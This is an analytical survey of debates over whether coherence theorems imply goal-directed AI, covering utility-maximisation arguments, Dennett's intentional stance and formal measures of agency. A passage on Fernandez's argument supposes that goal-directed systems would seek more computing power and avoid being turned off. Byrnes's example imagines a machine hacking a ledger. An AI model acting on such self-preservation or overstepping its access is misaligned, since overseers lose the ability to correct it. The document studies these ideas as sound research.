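| --- | --- | --- |
| the apple | the apple | an apple is worth at least as much as an orange |
| the orange | the orange | an orange is worth at least as much as an apple |
| the apple | the orange | they are worth exactly the same |
| the orange | the apple | they are worth exactly the same |

The last two policies are consistent only if the machine is indifferent. If a policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A at an earlier time t, then V(A, t) must equal V(B, t), so the final states that the policy goes on to reach from A and from B are also worth the same. If a chain of these equalities connects all the final states, only the trivial values remain. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct nontrivial values that make the policy optimal.

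Their own example is a policy that always stays put in a world where the agent could go from any state to any other. It keeps an apple when it could have an orange, and an orange when it could have an apple, so every state has to be as good as every other. The twitching robot is rather like this. If it could rearrange the things around it however it liked but only twitches, it leaves the world as it found it, and the theorem excludes it. The theorem doesn't exclude a thermostat, because a thermostat brings the room to about the same temperature whatever temperature it starts at.

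However, the theorem excludes few policies if we allow ties. Suppose there are three fruits, and the machine can swap any of them for any other in the last round. Of its 27 possible policies, the theorem excludes only the six that require all three fruits to be worth the same. These are the policies in which each starting fruit leads to a different final fruit. With ten fruits, there are ten billion policies, and the theorem excludes fewer than one in 2,700. If we forbid ties, it allows only ten, each of which always ends with the same fruit, whatever the starting point. So the strength of the result depends almost entirely on how much indifference we permit, which Ngo had already called a matter of opinion.

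Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence has content when an agent optimises "at a distance", meaning that it acts now for the sake of something later. If we could hand out rewards at every step, we could reward whatever the policy does by enough to outweigh the future, which is Shah's construction again. They compare this to electric fields, which can take any form if we can place charges anywhere but are much more limited in a vacuum. They say that people who call coherence empty usually don't understand what it means, though they exempt Shah, who knew that the point was misleading by itself. The theorem also doesn't involve dealers or money pumps, so the objection that nobody will ever try to exploit you doesn't apply to it.

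### What the theorem leaves open

A state can contain a record of the past. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* imagined a building with two doors and two prize rooms. Going to Room A from the front door and Room B from the side door is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. But if each final state includes a record of the route, and going straight ahead earns a bonus of 3, the same policy can be optimal. Wentworth replied that there must be a lot of "empty space" between the things an agent cares about directly, and that coherence limits what the agent does in that space.

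Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added that the theorem doesn't constrain an agent's behavior if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same end. Wentworth conceded the point. Byrnes thinks that in the real world different paths can lead to the same end, at least as far as anyone can measure. For example, a machine that cares what a history ledger will contain in 2050 could do as it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the machine really cares about trajectories, and that the ledger is just a way to make it do so.

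Another critic accepted the mathematics but saw no argument that a superintelligence would care about the kinds of outcomes that make a utility maximiser frightening. Wentworth answered that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans has to approximately maximise a utility function over distant things. The critic still saw a large gap between a system that has plans and preferences about some resource and one that single-mindedly maximises it. Wentworth's answer applies to systems that make and carry out long-term plans, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system has to do so.

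Wentworth and Shah had already partly resolved this disagreement. Wentworth expects coherence theorems to be substantially informative even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed that they can be informative about a particular system once we know its resources and how it would behave in other circumstances. He objected only to arguments whose sole assumption about an AI is that it is intelligent. Wentworth called this a fair answer.

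If we need an agent's whole policy before we can apply the theorem, there is nothing left to predict. We can make a prediction if we assume from the start that the machine cares about what it holds at closing time and is not indifferent. If we then see it swap a melon for an apple when it could have had an orange, we should expect it to make the same choice when it has a pear to swap. But the critics want someone to defend the starting assumption. The theorem allows for small errors, but its proof also requires the agent to observe the complete state of the world, which no real agent can do.

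### Money as a measuring stick

The theorem excludes the traveller if states are cities, because she travels from one to the next in a circle. If the state also includes how much money she has, the theorem no longer excludes her. Every ride leaves her with less money, so her policy is optimal for someone who wants to have as little money as possible.

If someone pays to swap pizza toppings in a circle, we can call her incoherent only by assuming that she would rather have more money. Wentworth calls a resource of this kind a "measuring stick of utility". It must add up across decisions, so that two payments of $1 make $2, and having more of it must be better if nothing else changes. With such a resource, she can't have a utility function over toppings. She may have one over her history of topping changes, but Wentworth doesn't think we should care about such cases, any more than about a rock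 that "optimises" for being a rock. We care about systems that push some part of the world into a small range of states, and a system that throws away money and energy will usually be bad at that. He admits that this argument is intuitive and not mathematical.

The hard part is recognising a measuring stick that nobody has labelled. One version of the problem is to write a program that finds the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. Wentworth thinks a good solution would let us say which physical systems contain agents without specifying the agents in advance. Readers pointed out that a resource under an enemy's control makes you worse off, so we may have to identify the agent before we can identify its resources. They also noted that people often want to be richer than their neighbours, not just richer, and that it is unclear whether someone who understands the world extremely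 well, but has no money or contacts yet, has resources.

Wentworth later stopped relying on resources, and the toy theorem needs only a distinction between near and far in time. He still thinks it is easy to argue that future AI systems will use money and energy efficiently, because people care about both and can measure waste. This prediction is plausible and useful to a designer, but it is based on what trainers measure.

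### Asking what predicts a system best

Ronny Fernandez accepts that we can describe anything as an expected utility maximiser. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he argues that a system will seem goal-directed to you if this description is your best way of predicting it.

Treating a system as if it had goals might be the best way to predict it because it saves effort. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. It might also be the best way because it gives the shortest description. To predict the twitching robot, Fernandez could send you a few lines of Python that print "twitch" over and over. He could instead send a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one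 that the robot's peculiar utility function ranks highest, but that program would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compares that utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and did it, which also fits anything that happens.

Fernandez then tries to recover the conclusion about risk. If we know a system's goal better than we know its specific behaviour, we often predict that behaviour by imagining what we would do with the same goal. We would probably want more computing power, and we wouldn't want anyone to turn us off. He therefore expects most systems that are best modelled as maximisers to behave this way too.

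Shah had proposed a similar account of goal-directedness himself, but he thinks it proves too much as an argument about risk. Many people without technical knowledge, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, so the argument would imply that they should worry about laptops taking over the world. Another reader pointed out that a mouse also seems goal-directed, and suggested that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser our best model describes.

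Fernandez's criterion excludes the robot and is designed to take prediction into account, so it does better than Shah's construction on both counts, but it is less useful to a designer. As another commenter noted, she would have to work out a proposed AI's behaviour or study its structure to find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and either would let her ask directly whether it is likely to deceive her. She also learns little from the criterion about which goal the machine has, since Armstrong and Mindermann's murderous hospital administrator takes hardly more code than the benevolent one.

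### Three sources of pressure

A theorem can't change a machine, so Grace looks for causes that would make systems more coherent over time. An inconsistent machine or its makers may have a reason to correct the inconsistency, and the machine may lose out to more consistent competitors.

Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes saying yes. But if it is actually motivated by gym memberships, better memberships and money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason to settle on one set of weights.

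Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, the twitching robot may have conflicting preferences, and if it can notice and fix them, its behaviour will change.

Grace also considers a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks that as it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on trading about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or wanting to ride a dolphin. Settling on one rate also reduces waste, just as a car gets further if its two drivers stop taking turns driving to different places. Grace concludes that pressure towards coherence is generally also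 pressure towards goal-directedness in the intuitive sense.

Some odd preferences would survive. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change, though its owner might want it to. If she has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and her AI buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them could have got the ball for $2 less.

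Grace doesn't know how strong any of this is. People still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, lists what has to be true before an entity will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
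- It responds by becoming more coherent, and doesn't just conclude that losing money is good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Competition can push agents toward coherence without any of this self-knowledge. *Agency and Coherence* describes an imagined population of replicators with random reflexes. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A, while others never undo their own work and so make more progress. If this progress helps them reproduce, they spread. Once there are many coherent agents, they can exploit the remaining incoherent ones, which makes incoherence a greater disadvantage. Most machine learning systems train alone, so they face weaker pressure of this kind.

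Coherence may also have drawbacks. One commenter supposed that a coherent agent needs one unit of time per step, while a sloppier rival needs 0.99 but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the sloppy agent has a 50.5% chance of winning over 68 steps. It is more likely than not to win any race up to that length, but not a longer one. An agent might also find an easy trick that protects it against one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure to make its preferences coherent in general.

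### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah told Grace that she had misunderstood which argument he was attacking. He had objected to people who infer that a machine must care about something because it is intelligent. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program built from encoded specialist knowledge) wouldn't care about anything, and he had similar doubts about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thinks the coherence argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that these things are probably fairly simple, but then we have assumed some goal-directedness at the start.

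Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly. A creature that twitches because of flickering, conflicting urges has weak goals, and it may turn into one that pursues some of them systematically. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments support this step from weak goals to strong ones. The arguments don't support the step from intelligence to weak goals, which Shah considers a relatively weak part of the case for AI risk. Neither knew how strong the pressure toward coherence is, but both expected it to disappear for systems with no goals. Grace also suggested that Shah use "entail" instead of "imply" in his title, because people often take "imply" to mean "make likely". The title now uses "entail".

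The agreement makes the argument more modest and easier to use. A designer whose system starts with conflicting goals should not count on the conflict to keep it harmless, since training or competition may remove it. But she still needs another way to find out whether her system has goals in the first place, because coherence doesn't show this.

Ngo thinks that Grace and Shah skipped a more basic problem. Grace says that coherence depends on an agent's real preferences, but she ends up defining them as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That is a behavioural definition, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection applies to it too. He doesn't deny that anything with weak goals has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser, but he says that nobody, including him, knows what that claim means for a real agent.

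### Utility as a structure that minds approximate

Yudkowsky doesn't expect to find a utility function written down inside a mind. In a passage quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, he compares the mind to someone doing a long piece of arithmetic. No part of her brain checks her statements against all the numbers, yet if each step follows the rules, the result is true of them. In the same way, training might stop a system from trading five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, which would leave it one apple short. Each correction is local, but Yudkowsky argues that together they make the system an imperfect shadow of an expected utility maximiser, and that its power comes from the consistency between its parts.

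In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky tested this idea on an agent that refuses money out of honour. Yudkowsky suggested that we might see honour as helping the agent reach a destination over time. Ngo objected that people often don't think of their principles this way, citing the instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky replied that the agent doesn't need to understand why its principle works, just as people can count sheep without knowing why two and two make four.

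Ngo then pointed out that evolution shaped people for a different environment. He thought they could pursue goals effectively in a new one only if they reflected on what they were doing or if the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that simple patterns carry over to situations that are only slightly alike.

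Honour could provide a test. If a person values honour only as a means to something else, such as a good reputation, she should take the money when the sum is large enough and nobody will find out. If she still refuses, we could say that she values honour for itself, or that she is following a habit that served her ancestors well. Both explanations fit, but we would choose between them only after seeing what she did. They predict very little unless somebody says beforehand what the honour is for.

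### Ngo's demand for predictions

Ngo asked whether the successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon.

Ngo said he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes plenty, but that they are usually already obvious from common sense. For example, it predicts that people have stronger and weaker desires, consider some events likelier than others, and let both guide what they do. It also predicts that someone will look for a way around a regulation that stops her from making money. He compared these to the evolutionary prediction that people will enjoy sex, which nobody finds impressive because everyone already knew it.

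Ngo didn't find this reassuring. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection. He expected a deep theory to turn up in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he should get credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed too easy to him. He would have loved detailed predictions, but humans and natural selection were the only two major examples of general optimisation, and he would rather reason from those than give up.

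He did offer one prediction about AI. A large neural network trained until it solves many new kinds of problems will tend to give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible futures, and it will roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between competing plans. This is a substantive prediction about both the network's internal workings and its behavior.

The moon landing is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. It shows that abilities shaped in one environment can work in a very different one, which matters for predicting what an AI could do. But people who can fly to the moon still violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem. Yudkowsky can say that they approximate the ideal well enough to get there, and a sceptic can say that they got there without coming very close to it. Both accounts fit the evidence, and we can't use either to predict how coherent the next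 capable system will be.

After the debate, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity can make a bold prediction about a new planet, but probability theory and calculus are tools, and for tools we should ask how we know that a particular thing resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial settings. Otherwise, he said, asking how expected utility theory is wrong about AI is a bit like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money also "flows".

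Wentworth came closest to giving Ngo what he wanted. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, and each loop may use up energy. He predicted that at any time we could assign a value to each chemical in a cell's metabolism, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He hadn't seen any data on this. If biologists found an exception, he would expect it to have some useful function they hadn't noticed. If it had none, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory. Ngo called it a very useful example and wanted more like it.

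This prediction excludes some cells, and a laboratory could test it because biochemists already have a list of the chemicals and know which reactions use up energy. For a large neural network, someone would first have to work out what belongs on such a list.

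## What it means to treat a system as an agent

A researcher may not know what to look for inside a large neural network, but she can still watch and try to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks this is enough to decide whether a system has beliefs and goals. Under Fernandez's criterion, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to describe it as a maximiser, which is close to Dennett's much older view.

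### Dennett's three stances

Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a system will do. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts and works out that a cooling metal strip will bend until it closes a circuit. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the parts and assumes that the device does what its makers built it to do, which is to turn on the heater below 20 degrees. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is too cold and that the heater would help. They predict that it will therefore turn on the heater.

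The physical stance works in principle for everything, but it can take huge effort. The design and intentional stances are quicker but less safe, since both give the wrong answer if the strip has rusted solid. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we take the physical stance towards the weather and the design stance towards a computer, and that we take the intentional stance towards organisms all the time because it works.

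Dennett goes further and claims that if we can reliably predict a system in a wide range of situations by taking the intentional stance, it really does have beliefs and desires. He thinks no further fact could show otherwise.

Dennett's criterion doesn't include everything whose behaviour we can predict by assigning it beliefs and desires. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and picked its beliefs and desires to match. Taking the stance towards a thermostat does teach us something, but not much, because "turn on the heater below 20 degrees" gives the same predictions in fewer words.

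*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, which it calls the unity condition.

An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical process explains all of this behavior and only this behavior. When we say the animal wants food, we group together events that a physiologist would have no reason to group. Saying that a thermostat wants a certain temperature seems to add no such grouping, because one bending strip already explains every time it closes the switch.

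### Beliefs and a goal in one package

Dennett doesn't say exactly how useful the stance has to be. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, set usefulness aside and formalise the weaker idea that a system behaves as if it were pursuing some goal as well as possible. They prove their results in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

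They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but nothing about its insides. She describes it as a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, with new probabilities. For example, a thermostat that has just read 17 degrees is a transducer that turns the heater on, and after reading 22 it becomes one that turns the heater off. A transducer specifies how the system would respond to any future inputs, so it is a policy in the sense used so far.

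To attribute beliefs and a goal, the theorist describes a second transducer, called a teleo-environment, which faces the other way. It takes the system's outputs as its inputs and returns sensor readings. At every step it also produces a signal that means either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The attributed goal is to make success happen at least once. Write S(π, ε) for the probability that this ever happens when policy π runs in teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal if

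S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every other policy π′.

The theorist may then treat the system as an ideally rational agent that believes it is in ε and wants to succeed there. McGregor and colleagues call this attribution permissible.

Our theorist could attribute to the thermostat the belief that it is in a cold room that the heater can warm, and the goal that the room reach 20 degrees. This attribution is permissible because turning on the heater is optimal given that belief and goal. But it doesn't explain why the thermostat then keeps the room at 20 degrees, since the goal is achieved once the room first reaches that temperature. The teleo-environment represents where the system supposedly thinks it is, so it needn't resemble the real room. The theorist may choose any environment that makes the behaviour optimal.

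### Every system passes

With so much freedom, the theorist can always find an interpretation. If she interprets a system as believing that success is impossible, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. McGregor and colleagues call this the doom environment.

For a deterministic system, one that never acts at random, she can find an interpretation that fits no other policy. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance of success at each step for as long as the system does exactly what its policy prescribes, and that after any departure it is in the doom environment for ever. A system that departs at the first step has only that step's chance of success, which is 3/4. One that departs at the second step has two chances, so it succeeds with probability

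1 − (1/4)² = 15/16.

A system that never moves succeeds with probability 1. We can say that the lectern believes it will have no chance of success if it ever moves, and its behaviour is the only optimal one.

A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal in this way. Suppose it tosses a coin once to decide between left and right, and afterwards behaves the same either way. Its chance of success is the average of the chances from always choosing left and always choosing right. At least one of those two policies must do at least as well as the average, so the random policy isn't uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A policy can be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, and being deterministic has little to do with being an agent.

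This is the emptiness problem again. Shah wrote the twitching robot's policy into its rewards, and here the theorist writes the system's policy into its beliefs. Ngo also used odd beliefs to make the traveller who rides in circles count as rational, but those beliefs concerned money she might receive. The beliefs in the new construction only restate the system's behaviour and add a penalty for departing from it.

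McGregor and colleagues welcome the variety of interpretations because they think an observer can choose to take the intentional stance in more than one way. But they acknowledge that they cannot say which attributions are better, and they doubt anyone would learn much from the one based on doom. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance was useless there, and their formalism has no equivalent of that judgement. The formalism also ignores how a system represents a fact. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, and that difference might help explain her delays and mistakes.

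### How the attributed beliefs change

An agent's beliefs should also change sensibly as it learns. In this framework they do, with a twist.

Suppose a stranded robot needs one message to reach its rescuers and can't hear any reply. Its first message has a 90% chance of getting through. If that message arrives, the rescuers will listen on channel A from then on. Otherwise they will listen on channel B. A second message on channel A would arrive only if the first one did, so the robot's overall chance of success would stay at 90%. A second message on channel B would raise it to 100%. So the robot does best to use channel B, even though the rescuers are nine times as likely to be listening on channel A.

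To explain the robot's choices by its beliefs, we have to say that it now believes the first message failed. McGregor and colleagues prove in general that if a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any action and sensor reading it is still optimal for an updated one. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, except that it also treats "no success yet" as something the system has observed. This is reasonable, since the system's actions matter only if it hasn't succeeded. Ordinary updating is enough if the theorist redescribes the environment so that success happens at most once.

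The result can fail for systems with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. She wants the second exit, but she can't remember whether she has passed one. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability

p × (1 − p),

which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Tossing a coin is therefore uniquely best among the policies that need no memory, so a system with limits can be both random and uniquely specified. But suppose she passes the first exit. Her updated belief should be that the next exit is the right one, and anyone who believed that would leave for certain. She tosses the coin again. A theorist can still say that the driver is doing as well as she can, but not that her beliefs keep up with events. Every real machine has limited memory, so this problem could arise for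 any of them, though some kinds of limit are harmless.

### Agent or device?

The doom interpretation contains a complete copy of the behaviour it explains, which suggests preferring interpretations that are short. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing two kinds of description. A device description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An agent description states a goal, and a planning procedure works out the outputs. The observer starts with even odds and updates on what she sees:

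P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals on her list, and M_device is the corresponding average for the device descriptions. In the most general version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight.

Suppose a machine makes 30 yes-or-no choices. A table that lists them takes 30 bits, so its weight is 2⁻³⁰. If a goal that takes 12 bits to state correctly implies all 30 choices, its weight is 2⁻¹², and it outweighs the table by a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144. After only ten choices, the table would take ten bits and outweigh the goal by a factor of four. A shorter rule can also outweigh the goal. If the machine says yes every time and the rule "always yes" takes five bits, the rule outweighs the goal by a factor of 128. The same comparison rules out treating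 the lectern as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a few cases informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives a better explanation. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a mechanism or as an agent with a goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has a network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. Listing the network's apparently arbitrary weights would take a very long description, but "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the network counts as an agent although it only reacts to the board.

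They also tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. In the table, a lower score means that the description predicted the path better, and each point is a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
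| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The clumsy path in the fourth row favours the agent description by almost 100,000 to one, because the balloon is so hard to reach. Neither description fits random movement well. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. The device description scored 64.5, where lower is better. The description of an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and that of an agent that occasionally changes its goal scored 30.3. An observer who hadn't thought of agents that change goals would have called the triangle a device.

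These results depend on the lists. If "run in circles" had been one of the goals, the first row could have come out differently. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues doubt that the method can in principle separate agents from other systems. It assumes that we already have a well-defined class of each.

Our comparison also favoured the 12-bit goal because we didn't count the length of the planning procedure. Suppose that procedure takes 200 bits. A device description could then include both the procedure and the goal in 212 bits, and would predict every choice the agent description does. If we counted the planning procedure in both descriptions, they would tie. Orseau and colleagues recognise the problem. They consider penalising devices for computing time as well, but worry that this might make everything look like an agent, and suggest counting the length of a goal twice to compensate.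 That would cut the goal's lead in our example from 2¹⁸ to 2⁶.

### Goals that are cheaper than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who describes her wider research programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), has a definition that deals with this problem. The idea is that an agent's behaviour should be much harder to produce than its goal and beliefs are to state. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but playing chess well takes a lot of work.

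Length alone doesn't capture that work, because "whatever is best for this goal, given these beliefs" is itself a short description of the behaviour. Kosoy therefore adds the cost of computation. Her measure C combines the length of a program with the time and memory it needs, both when the system acts and in advance, which roughly corresponds to training. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

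C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a standard starting point that gives more weight to simple worlds. Suppose a chess program's goal takes 50 units to state, its beliefs are 100 units from that starting point, and the simplest policy that plays as well takes 1,000 units to state. Then g is 1,000 − 50 − 100 = 850.

A utility function that rewards exactly what the twitching robot does contains the robot's policy, so it is about as complex as the policy, and g is close to zero. An interpretation based on doom also fails, because its beliefs contain the policy. A designer cannot raise the score by making simple behaviour needlessly complicated, because the comparison includes simpler policies that do just as well.

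A critic objected that a few extra lines of code can turn any policy into a reward function, so the reward function should never be much shorter than the policy. Kosoy answered that this is true of reward functions contrived in this way, which is why her definition rejects them. She calls a policy intelligent when it has another reward function that is far shorter than the policy.

I think this is the best answer to the emptiness problem so far. It excludes the robot and the lectern without requiring a list of acceptable goals. But nobody can calculate g for a large neural network, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating it as an open question. She also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined goal, meaning that acting on any one of the goals that explain its behaviour would serve the others almost as well. She later said that her formal statement of this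 was probably false, though another version might work. If one does, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would matter less, because an AI could help someone without knowing exactly which goal she has.

### How much does a goal help us predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Researchers can already calculate this measure, at least for small systems.

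In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We don't want to assume that the mouse is perfect, so we consider every level of success it could have. For each level we use the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. The best prediction here is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability we gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

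0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score. A system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident, and that anyone who prefers can give it a negative score. A thermostat scores as high as the perfect mouse if we describe it as choosing between on and off and count only whether the room ends up comfortable.

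When the goal is unknown, the researchers look for the one that gives the highest score. They tried this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the target area larger, the best policy's score for the official goal fell, because doing well by luck became easier. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policy was heading for the nearest squares of the target, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted its behaviour better. A designer might well want to know that her system looks as if it has a narrower goal than the one she wrote down.

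The measure avoids the problem raised by Shah's construction only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. But if the restriction excludes what the system cares about, its score may be misleadingly low.

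The lectern's score depends on how we describe its options. If we describe staying put as its only option, its maximum score is the logarithm of one, which is zero. If we describe it as choosing between staying put and moving, it scores 0.69 for the goal of staying put.

The score also depends on where the system spends its time, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system might eventually reveal its goals more reliably, but they consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

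### Unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar situations

The intentional stance works for people, mice and thermostats partly because we know roughly what goals to attribute to them. Ngo objected in 2020 that the stance works only when we have such knowledge, which we don't have for a huge neural network. Our sense of how goals lead to behaviour comes mostly from humans, and whether it applies to an AI is one of the questions we wanted a theory of agency to answer.

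Kosoy replied to Ngo that her definition could be seen as a formal version of the stance and doesn't count every behaviour as goal-directed. It also doesn't require anyone to guess the goal. But the methods that researchers can run in practice still need something like a guess. Orseau and colleagues supplied four balloons, and MacDermott and colleagues have to choose the variables that a goal might concern. If an AI has strange goals, the right variable may be one nobody thought to include. Ngo's objection therefore seems right in practice, although a poor guess at least produces a low score, which researchers can take as a warning.

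Shah agrees that the stance explains what people mean by agency, but doesn't think it can support an argument about AI risk. He made the point in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's chapter for readers interested in AI safety. Suppose we have predicted an AI's behaviour successfully so far by treating it as an agent, but never in a situation that involved human extinction. People who fear the AI say it will do something new and terrible because it is an agent. But if "agent" only means that the stance predicts the AI's behaviour, we still need a reason to expect the stance to keep working when it predicts a catastrophe. The stance can fail in a new situation, as it did with the fruit machine that follows the rule "toss, then keep", which looked like an agent comparing values until the stallholder changed the prizes.

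A commenter replied that we can require more of the stance by calling a system an agent only if the beliefs and goals we attribute to it also predict what it does in new situations. To find such attributions, we would probably need to know something about how the system works and what training tends to produce. The commenter accepted that these are extra assumptions, but thought it useful to start from the stance because it shows what the assumptions have to explain.

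Under this reply, calling a system an agent is now a prediction that could fail, which makes the label more informative. Accepting this reply also means conceding most of what Shah wanted, because the definition alone gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Any such reason has to come from evidence about how the system works or from trends in how such systems behave.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

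Each of these methods involved a choice by the observer, such as which goals to list or which options to give the lectern. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

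- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A neural network's boundary could include all its layers or just the last few.
- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball only gets knocked over. But when researchers try to detect this difference in a causal model, the answer can depend on which variables they put in the model.
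- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals, we need a principle such as simplicity or usefulness.
- **Adaptation.** A machine that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule itself counts.

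Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that a frame is necessary, but I don't think this makes the choice of frame arbitrary. A train passenger's speed also depends on a frame. It is zero relative to her seat and perhaps 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, and physicists have an exact rule for converting one to the other. Nobody has such a rule for agency yet, but we can judge a frame by how well it helps us predict, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest developing Dennett's view into a principle of this kind.

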